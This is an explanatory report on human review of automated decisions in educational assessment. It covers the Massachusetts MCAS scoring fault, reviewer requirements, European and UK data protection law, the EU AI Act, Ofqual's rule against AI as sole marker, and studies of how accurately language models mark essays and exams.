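# Human review of algorithmic decisions in educational assessment: when a reviewer can and cannot challenge the result

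## What separates a human sign-off from a real chance to challenge the result?

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person checks a result that software has produced, such as an exam mark, an accusation of cheating or a fraud score on a benefit claim. Schools, exam bodies and public agencies often point to this review when people worry about automation. The reviewer is the person who checks the result for the institution, and the affected person is the student, claimant or other individual the decision is about. An arrangement has a "human in the loop" if a person must act before the automated output takes effect. *Humans in the Loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) links the spread of such arrangements in the 2010s to high-profile failures in automated systems.

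An effective challenge is a process in which somebody is likely to notice a wrong output, overrule it and correct it. Having a human reviewer does not guarantee this, because the review may be nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but has little chance of changing a wrong result. The paperwork can look the same in both cases.

### A zero out of seven

In the summer of 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, compared essays from the state test, the MCAS, with their scores and thought they did not match. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. Two were off by one and two points, and she gave the third, which had scored zero out of seven, a six. After the news reached the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE), its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays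 scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that a technical fault caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, and that Cognia rescored them.

Human review was already in place before the teacher noticed a problem. According to DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a computer gives the first score to essays in grades 3–8, and trained scorers then read 10% of them as a check. For the child with the zero, this review was close to nominal, because there was about a 90% chance that nobody would read the essay. The check is meant to compare human and machine scores across the whole test, and even there a fault of this size is hard to see. A random 10% sample would have included roughly 140 faulty scores among some 75,000 essays, few enough to be easily hidden by ordinary disagreements between scorers. DESE says it learned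 of the fault during the period in which districts report problems.

The teacher's challenge worked because the teacher could read the essay, could tell that a zero was absurd, and had superiors who passed the matter to a body that could rescore the essay. Some of that was luck, since the Office of Student Assessment Services' *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025), a training presentation, told schools that they would see only about half of the essays from grades 3–8. It also listed essays among the "hand-scored" items, so a teacher who relied on it would have assumed that a person had already read the work. Its examples of discrepancies to report were mostly clerical, such as missing results and wrong student numbers, and it set the reporting window for August 6–11, some weeks after the date Crocker-Roberge gives for the teacher's report. There was no formal appeal either, because the score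 appeals in DESE's *Standards for Competency Determination and Local Graduation Requirements* cover only grade 10, and only a superintendent or a superintendent's delegate can file one.

### What the software does

Automated marking covers any system that assigns marks to student work, from rule-based engines to large language models. The Massachusetts engine learns from thousands of essays that human scorers have marked, and staff test it on further human-scored essays before using it. The Texas engine also estimates its own confidence, and answers with low confidence go to a human scorer. The Texas Education Agency found in *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* that the engine performed poorly on the answers it sent to humans. This suggests that the filter picks out hard cases, but it does not catch mistakes the engine makes with high confidence.

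Exam standardisation models adjust grades across whole cohorts to keep results comparable between schools or years, so one student's grade can depend on other students' results. AI-text detectors estimate whether an AI model wrote a text. Proctoring software monitors candidates in remote exams, usually through their camera and screen, and flags behaviour that might indicate cheating. Outside education, public agencies use risk scores to rank people by, for example, how likely they are to commit fraud or stay unemployed for a long time.

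A reviewer who doubts an essay mark can check it by reading the essay. Reading the essay is less help in checking a detector's percentage, because the text seldom settles who wrote it.

### Checking before the decision, challenging after it

A reviewer checks a decision before it takes effect, whereas the person affected challenges it afterwards. Reviewers see many cases but rarely know the people involved, and they work for the institution that bought the software. The person affected knows their own case well and has every reason to pursue it, but cannot change the result and may not know that software produced it.

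*Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) argues that reviewers are given responsibility without power. It also argues that human review cannot keep pace with machines, because an institution with enough staff to examine every decision until they could defend it as their own would not need the automation. This is a strong argument against reviewing every decision, but a weaker one against reviewing only those where errors are likely or serious. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play in running AI systems, distinguishes being in the loop from providing oversight. Someone who approves every output without scrutiny does only the first, whereas someone who monitors the system and can step in may provide better oversight without reviewing each case. The distinction also matters legally, because European data protection law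 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those with no meaningful human involvement.

Later challenges catch some errors that reviewers miss. Texas schools can ask for rescoring, and *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reported that thousands of reading results improved after humans rescored written answers. But someone has to make the challenge. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not know the procedure or may fear that using it will count against them. A small number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the results were right.

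### Five things a reviewer needs

Whether a reviewer can correct a wrong result depends on competence, time, authority, alternative evidence and records.

A competent reviewer can judge the student's work and knows how the software tends to fail. A reviewer without this competence can find a wrong mark plausible. Practice on real mistakes helps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes training on cases known to be wrong among its principles for human overseers.

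Reviewers need enough time to challenge a result. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which twelve people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check marks given by OpenAI's o4-mini model on two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Most participants began by re-marking everything, but all four groups concluded that this was not achievable. They came to prefer checking a subset, such as the answers with zero or full marks, which might well have caught the zero in Lowell. The workshops did not measure how many errors participants caught, but a hurried reviewer is likely to accept the machine's mark on the remaining answers. Lack of time also makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it.

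Authority is the power to replace the automated result with a different one without being punished for it. Without that authority, a reviewer may see a mistake and sign anyway. A rule that permits overrides is not enough if managers judge reviewers by the number of cases they clear. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

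Alternative evidence is information about the case from outside the automated output under review, such as the student's essay, earlier work, or a conversation about how the student wrote the essay. Without it, a reviewer can only judge whether the output looks reasonable, and it usually does. Even with it, reviewers who see the automated score first tend to give a score close to it, an effect called anchoring. One remedy is parallel marking, in which a human and a machine mark the same work independently and someone investigates large differences. Massachusetts comes close to this in grade 10, where every essay receives one computer score and one human score.

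Records should show what the software produced, what the reviewer looked at and why the result stood or changed. Without them, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer checked the result carefully or simply approved it, and the affected person has little evidence to use in a challenge. Misleading records also do harm, as the "hand-scored" label in Massachusetts could have done.

Other writers give overlapping lists. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute ask what options, data and time the human gets, and what accountability comes with the decision. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that keep up the appearance of control "fictional human oversight". It proposes testing the reviewer's actual power through minimum review budgets, access to primary evidence and override routes that an organisation can measure.

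### The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues

The most exact philosophical account comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can reliably do that. Their answer is four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

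- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the person can disregard the recommendation and report problems to the supplier. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work, fails the test.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see that something is going wrong and what to do about it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
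- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can work so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

They hold that the first three amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible for the outcome and also means well. They add that effectiveness comes in degrees and that how much is enough depends on the setting.

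Much of this matches the five requirements. Authority is a form of causal power. Competence, time, alternative evidence and records all contribute to epistemic access, and extreme time pressure can also remove causal power if the chance to override passes before the reviewer can use it. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list. They reason that being competent means knowing what to do and being able to do it, so competence makes the four conditions more likely to hold but is not a further condition. That suits a philosophical definition, but a school choosing who will check marks still has to ask about competence directly, because it can assess someone's training far more easily than their epistemic access.

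Self-control and fitting intentions have no counterpart among the five, which is a real gap. A reviewer could have training, an hour per script and full power to override, and still be too bored to read the scripts. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops reported feeling tired, bored and useless. A reviewer's intentions can also be wrong for the task without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the software's ranking. An exam officer who must check marks and also publish them by Friday faces a similar conflict.

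Records matter more in the list of five because the four conditions describe one person at the moment of oversight, while a record also helps a student who later appeals and whoever hears the appeal. But Sterz and colleagues note that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. A sensible answer in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is to require reviewers to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the machine's result.

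### Why a good reviewer may correct few errors

A wrong result has to pass through several stages before anyone puts it right, and it can get stuck at each. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point when they write that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A simple model turns this into arithmetic:

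*share of wrong results corrected = share reviewed × share noticed × share overruled × share that take effect*

Each share is a fraction of what survived the stage before. "Share noticed", for example, is the detection rate among the wrong results that a reviewer actually looked at. The following numbers are invented. Suppose an engine gives 500 wrong marks:

| Stage | Share | Wrong marks remaining in the process |
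|---|---|---|
| A reviewer looks at the mark | 0.25 | 125 |
| The reviewer notices the error | 0.5 | 62.5 |
| The reviewer overrules the mark | 0.6 | 37.5 |
| The override takes effect | 0.9 | 33.75 |

About 34 of the 500 students, or just under 7%, get the right mark. Better training alone cannot fix such a system, because even if reviewers noticed every error they saw, the number would rise only to about 68. Three-quarters of the errors never reach a reviewer, and reviewers sometimes doubt a mark without challenging it.

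Reviewing every mark would multiply the corrections by four, to 135, but only if reviewers still noticed half of the errors. If the same staff had to check four times as many scripts and their detection rate fell from 0.5 to 0.125, the total would be back at 34. Choosing more carefully which marks to review often takes less work than reviewing more of them. In the model, corrections depend on the share of *wrong* results that a reviewer sees, and a filter that sends doubtful answers to humans can raise that share without adding to the workload.

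The override rate, the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers change, is easier to measure than anything in the table but much less informative. Suppose the 500 errors were among 10,000 marks, and reviewers checked a random quarter of the marks, correcting 38 of the 125 errors there and changing nothing else. The override rate would be 1.5%. A manager could read that as proof of an accurate engine, although reviewers had left the other 87 errors uncorrected. A high rate is just as hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends reading correction rates together with reviews of individual cases for this reason.

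The model counts marks one at a time, so it understates the effect a single discovery can have. In Lowell, a few doubtful essays led to the rescoring of about 1,400. The model also leaves out correct results that reviewers change to wrong ones, so the net gain could be smaller than 34, or even negative.

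## What do the law, regulators and AI developers require of the human reviewer?

In Europe, the main legal protection against automated decisions applies only if no human took a meaningful part in them. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out how much a reviewer must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It can apply to exam results because exam work is personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Nowak* (2017) that personal data includes both a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them.

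An institution may still take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards, so a student's exact rights against a public exam body may depend on national legislation.

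The right to obtain human intervention is separate from the right to contest a decision. Intervention means that a person looks at the case, while contesting means that the affected person argues the result is wrong and someone addresses the argument. Suppose a university officer reopens a cheating case, rereads the detector's percentage and confirms the penalty. The student has had human intervention of a sort, but nobody has considered their objections.

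The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, issued guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR and revised them in February 2018. Under these guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result does not count as a reviewer. If the affected person later asks for human intervention, the reviewer should also consider any further information that person provides. The regulators gave university admissions as an example of a decision with significant effects.

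### How courts have judged the human's role

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were concerned that applicants would otherwise lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to do so.

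Universities that buy AI-text detectors or proctoring software are in a similar position to those lenders. If a misconduct panel nearly always finds against students with high scores from the software, the score might count as the decision even though the panel signs the letter. The ruling may not reach that far, because SCHUFA produced its scores on its own account, whereas a proctoring company usually processes data on a university's instructions. The Court also set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. The override rate is some evidence of how strongly a panel draws on the score, but it is ambiguous.

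*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned the explanation people can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. The Court linked the right to an explanation to Article 22, since people can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

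In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Uber's systems had flagged possible fraud, and the company said that members of its risk team had examined the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had, and they had not spoken to the drivers. In a related case against another ride-hailing company, Ola, the court ordered Ola to disclose information about automated fraud scores and earnings profiles. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) also links a later €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

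The change between 2021 and 2023 matters for schools because both courts were judging the same review team. On appeal, Uber lacked proof that the team could and did reach its own conclusions. A university that defends a cheating finding by saying that "a member of staff reviewed the flag" could have the same difficulty.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

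- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and requires institutions to consider how far the decision relies on profiling.
- Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data or biometric data that identifies someone.
- Article 22C requires institutions to give people information about a significant automated decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
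- Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

An exam body can therefore let software award grades without a special exception, as long as it provides the Article 22C safeguards and has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Remote proctoring that identifies candidates by their faces probably comes under the stricter rules in Article 22B.

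The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists awarding grades among the decisions that may have a significant effect, and adds that a decision with little impact on most people could matter more to a child. It also distinguishes evaluating someone from applying a fixed rule that a human has set. By that reasoning, a machine that checks multiple-choice answers against a key is probably not taking a decision, but an engine that scores essays is.

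For human involvement to be meaningful, the draft expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

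The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's results unchecked. UK law does not apply in Massachusetts or Texas, but under the ICO's approach, any computer score there that no human had checked would count as solely automated, even if scorers checked the rest carefully.

The reviewer must also act before the institution applies the decision, so the possibility of a later appeal is not enough. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank sets credit limits automatically and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO classes this as lacking meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data does not count either.

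No final version of the guidance had appeared by 13 November 2026, when the regulator still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The Information Commission had taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, for which the regulator was still gathering evidence in the autumn (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). The details could therefore change, but the requirement for more than token involvement is unlikely to, because the statute itself contains the word "meaningful".

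### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to what people use them for. Its strictest duties, apart from outright bans, cover "high-risk" uses, and they apply even if a human takes the final decision. Annex III of the Act lists four educational uses:

- deciding on access or admission to educational institutions, or assigning people to them;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning;
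- assessing what level of education someone should receive or will be able to access;
- monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The EU AI Act's category for evaluating learning outcomes covers automated marking, and its category for monitoring students during tests covers proctoring. AI-text detectors are harder to classify, because the words "during tests" fit a detector used on exam answers better than one used on coursework. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer students' emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and adding a human reviewer would not make a banned system lawful.

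Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly binds the company that supplies the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the school or exam body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. The school or exam body must also tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

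Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the affected person a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies to decisions that are only partly automated. A student whose teacher had approved a machine's mark could therefore request an explanation, at least where the mark had serious consequences.

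Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026 to allow more time, and the reasons it gives are delayed technical standards and unfinished national arrangements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July and that education is among the areas with later deadlines. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26, will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

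Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. Steptoe notes that the amendment changes only the dates it specifically addresses, which suggests that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a student who asks for an explanation under Article 86 may well be told that the right does not apply yet.

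### Ofqual's rule that AI may not mark alone

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has a more direct rule. In September 2023, it told exam boards and other awarding organisations that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. *Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the qualifications sector* (Ofqual, 2024) gives two reasons. Ofqual's rules require human judgement in marking, and AI could introduce unfairness through bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how it awards marks. Ofqual calls this approach precautionary. It oversees about 11 million certificates a year, which employers and universities rely on.

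The requirement for human judgement comes from Ofqual's definition of an assessor. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, published by the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, quotes Ofqual's description of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and who uses criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. Gateway applies the rule to all its qualifications, including work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Like the ICO, Ofqual makes an exception for simpler software. It does not regard computer marking as AI if human experts have clearly set the marking scheme and the system cannot adapt beyond it.

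Ofqual was slightly less strict about remote exams in December 2023, when it said that using AI as the only invigilator was "unlikely to be compliant". Awarding organisations must follow Ofqual's general rules on malpractice in cases of suspected cheating with AI. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises them on reasonable steps to take.

Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy paper on 16 July 2026, but the rule on marking appears to have survived. In *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, repeats Ofqual's statement that the regulatory approach "remains the same". The exam technology company RM concludes in *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* that AI-only invigilation still seems incompatible with the requirements.

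The change is mainly in emphasis. Ofqual's 2024 introduction described new opportunities alongside new risks to coursework. The 2026 version adds efficiency, productivity and economic growth, and names the business secretary among the ministers who requested the paper. A week earlier, Ofqual's *Regulatory efficiency report 2026* (2026) described asking awarding organisations whether regulation was a barrier to innovative uses of AI. This suggests that Ofqual could loosen the rule, but it had not done so by July.

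The ban on AI as sole marker does not specify how much the human must do. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from January 2026, restates the ban and compares ways of combining people and software, but it is meant to encourage discussion, not set requirements. An examiner who reads every script and forms a judgement clearly meets the definition of an assessor. Approving AI marks on a screen is in a sense reviewing marking, but it is hard to see how an examiner could judge what the learner achieved without reading the work.

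### AI developers' usage policies

Companies that build large language models also set conditions on their use. These can cover places that European law does not reach.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 treated academic testing, accreditation and admissions as a high-risk use. Its examples included companies that run admissions tests, language tests and professional certification exams. Where the model's output directly affected individuals, a qualified professional in the field had to review it before the decision was final, and the organisation had to disclose its use of AI. These conditions applied to consumer-facing uses, and the examples did not include a teacher marking homework.

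OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies covered more of education but gave less detail. They prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including education, "without human review". They did not specify who should do the review or what it had to involve. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI required human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights. Its examples of high-risk areas did not include education.

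These policies give students weak protection. They are terms between a developer and its customer, so a student has no obvious way to enforce them. The developer also rarely sees how a school handles the output. Even the hurried graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops arguably provided "human review" as OpenAI's policy uses the term.

### What the rules leave out

The rules agree on competence and authority more than on anything else.

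| Rule | Competence | Time | Authority | Evidence to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Competence to change the decision | No minimum | Authority to change the decision | All relevant data, plus what the person adds when asking for intervention |
| ICO draft guidance | Training and qualifications to understand the system | Before the decision applies, but no minimum | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Data and factors behind the decision |
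| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | No minimum, but "necessary support" | Authority, and the ability to reverse an output | Not specified |
| Ofqual's sole-marker rule | A person who can judge work against criteria | No minimum | Not specified | The learner's work |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | A qualified professional in the field | Before the decision is final, but no minimum | Not specified | Not specified |

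None of these requirements sets a minimum time for a review, so an institution could argue that a trained examiner with full power to change marks meets them even with only a few seconds for each script. A regulator could reply that nobody can assess an essay in that time, but it would have to show this in each case.

The rules also differ in how well they cover alternative evidence. A reviewer who considers only the data behind a decision, as the ICO's draft expects, may miss an error caused by information the system lacked. For example, if proctoring software flags a student for repeatedly looking away from the screen, the recording may not show that the student has a visual impairment. The EU guidelines handle this better, but only once the affected person has asked for human intervention.

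### Do institutions gain by claiming that a human decided?

If human involvement exempts a decision from the safeguards for automated decisions, an institution has a reason to claim it even if the human does nothing useful. Suppose, for illustration, that an exam provider issues 10,000 machine marks. Having an examiner spend three minutes on each would take 500 hours. If the provider instead told students that the marks were automated and dealt with objections, that would take 100 hours, assuming 3% of students objected and each case took 20 minutes. Having someone click through the marks at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours, and if nobody questioned the arrangement, the provider would not have to offer the safeguards.

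Universities in England have another reason to have an expert assess students' work. The independent body that hears student complaints cannot overrule academic judgement, but Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this protection applies only if an expert has actually formed a view of the work.

Regulators do not count token human involvement. The Article 29 Working Party wrote that institutions cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the ICO's draft requires it to be active rather than "just a token gesture". *New ICO guidance on ADM*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the draft puts more weight than before on the reviewer's capacity. An institution can provide the safeguards or make the human involvement meaningful, and having a reviewer click through the marks does neither. Chambers' *What does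 the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* sets out the same two options for employers.

The new UK law also makes it easier for an exam body to admit that its marking is solely automated. Under the old Article 22, such marking needed one of the exceptions. Now the exam body can usually continue if it provides the safeguards. Even with a human reviewer, it must still follow data protection principles such as fairness and accuracy, as well as equality and administrative law. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on London's public services, makes this last point about automated decisions generally.

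The AI Act weakens the incentive further, because a human sign-off does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. But Article 6 exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, or that check completed human work without replacing or influencing it. The Act gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's past grading. A supplier might therefore be tempted to describe a marking engine as a mere aid to the teacher. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a tool whose suggested marks teachers usually accept would hardly be preparatory.

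The regulators' answer is legally convincing but less reassuring in practice, because somebody first has to discover that the review was nominal. A student who hears that a teacher approved the mark has little reason to suspect this. In the UK, Article 22C requires institutions to give people information about a decision only if it is *solely* automated, so an institution that wrongly classifies its marking as human may also withhold the information that would reveal the mistake. The student could still ask for their personal data, but would have to know what to look for. Litigation can also be slow, as it was for the Uber drivers, who got their ruling after almost three years.

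Institutions do seem to misjudge this. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An older example is A-level grading in England in 2020, when the government cancelled exams and exam boards calculated grades with a statistical model that Ofqual had designed. The ICO reported at the time that Ofqual did not consider this automated decision-making, since teachers and exam board officers were involved. The teachers had supplied predicted grades and ranked their students, which under the 2026 draft looks more like providing data than taking the decision. The officers' involvement would count only if they had assessed each student's grade and could change it.

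An institution that follows the rules in good faith may still correct few errors. The legal tests cover the reviewer's training, powers and place in the process, but not the share of errors the reviewer catches. An examiner could meet every criterion in the ICO's draft, read each script and agree with most of the machine's wrong marks, and those marks would still count in law as human decisions.

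## Can reviewers tell when the machine is wrong?

Anyone who read the Lowell essay could see that a zero was absurd, but few machine errors are so obvious. The number of errors reviewers catch depends partly on the reviewers and partly on the kinds of errors the software makes.

### Essay marks that drift towards the middle

*AI in University Assessment*, from the University of Cambridge-led research project OpRaise, compared AI marks with human marks on 761 essays volunteered by 125 psychology students. Three UK universities had marked the essays between 2022 and 2025. The researchers had three large language models mark them again: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since superseded all three. The researchers tried 27 combinations of instructions on each model, from a one-line request to a full marking rubric with the expected spread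 of marks, and kept the best combination for each.

UK universities usually mark essays out of 100 and sort the marks into classes: first (70 and above), upper second (60–69), lower second (50–59), third (40–49) and fail. The table compares the human marks with a weighted average of the three models' marks.

| University | Essays | Type of work | Same class as the human mark | Average difference in marks |
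|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | Invigilated exams | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 172 | Exams and coursework | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | Coursework | 35% | 8.3 |

AI and human marks agreed on about 44% of the 761 essays. Human markers also disagree with each other. At Cambridge, the correlation between AI and human marks was close to what OpRaise would expect between two human markers, but it was lower at the other two universities.

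The models' main fault was giving middling marks to almost everything. On average, every model marked an essay several points lower than a human who had given it 75, and several points higher than a human who had given it 50. This probably helps to explain why agreement differed between universities. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that agreement was highest at Cambridge because the marks there had the narrowest range. If most essays deserve a mark in the 60s, a model that gives nearly every essay a mark in the 60s will often pick the right class.

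Errors like these are hard for a reviewer to spot. Suppose software halves every essay's distance from 60, which is near the stronger end of the compression that OpRaise measured. An essay that deserves 74 gets 67, so a first becomes an upper second. An essay that deserves 36 gets 48, so a fail becomes a third. Neither mark looks strange, and a reviewer who checked only zero or full marks, as the graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops came to prefer, would miss both essays because the software has moved their marks away from the extremes.

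Some of this drift would also appear between two human markers. Human marks depend partly on luck, so the essays with the highest marks include some that got a generous marker, and a second marker would tend to score them lower. But the models' marks were also much less spread out than the human ones. Gemini's marks at Cambridge had about half the spread of the human marks, which is probably too narrow to be explained by luck in the human marks alone.

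The models gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences. The effects were small, but these features had almost no relationship with the human marks. A reviewer who skims a fluent but shallow essay may overrate it too.

Running the same software again does little to help a reviewer find mistakes. When OpRaise had each model re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed with one another more closely than with the human markers. If a reviewer checks a mark with a second model, it may therefore repeat the first model's mistake, and the reviewer may wrongly conclude that the mark is correct.

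### A high correlation with a bias

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, reports closer agreement on a different kind of work, a handwritten midterm exam. AlGhamdi, who teaches computer graphics at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, marked the exam with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model read files and carry out long tasks by itself. The model was again Claude Opus 4.6. Sixty students, who wrote in a mixture of Arabic and English, agreed to take part. AlGhamdi marked 35 of their papers without seeing the AI's marks.

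On the 20 papers set aside for measuring agreement, the correlation between the AI's totals and AlGhamdi's was 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. A correlation shows whether two markers put students in the same order with similar gaps between them. It does not show whether they give the same marks, and software that added three marks to every paper would still have a correlation of 1 with the human. Claude's totals were on average 0.68 marks higher than AlGhamdi's, on an exam marked out of 20. For about 95% of papers, the expected difference ranged from 0.66 marks below the human total to 2.01 above it. (AlGhamdi's discussion gives these limits the wrong way round.)

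An extra 0.68 marks makes little difference to a student in the middle of a grade. But the pass mark was 10, so a student who deserved 9.5 would on average get just over 10 and pass. Claude's instructions were to flag any total within two marks of a grade boundary. It flagged 46 of the 60 papers, mostly because of this rule. The rule protects students near a boundary, but the instructor still has to review most of the papers.

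The true disagreement was probably larger than these figures. Before calculating them, AlGhamdi compared the marks for individual answers and found that 116 of 440 pairs differed by at least half a mark. AlGhamdi went back to the marking scheme and corrected seven of the AI's marks and eleven human ones, raising eight of the human marks to match the AI's. AlGhamdi changed nothing on the other 15 papers, where Claude's totals in its first run were 1.18 marks above the human ones.

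The corrections also show that the human was sometimes wrong. AlGhamdi found mistakes by both the human and the AI because there were two independent marks to compare. A reviewer with only the AI's mark and explanation would have found it harder to spot mistakes, especially since AlGhamdi judged 95% of the explanations to be accurate.

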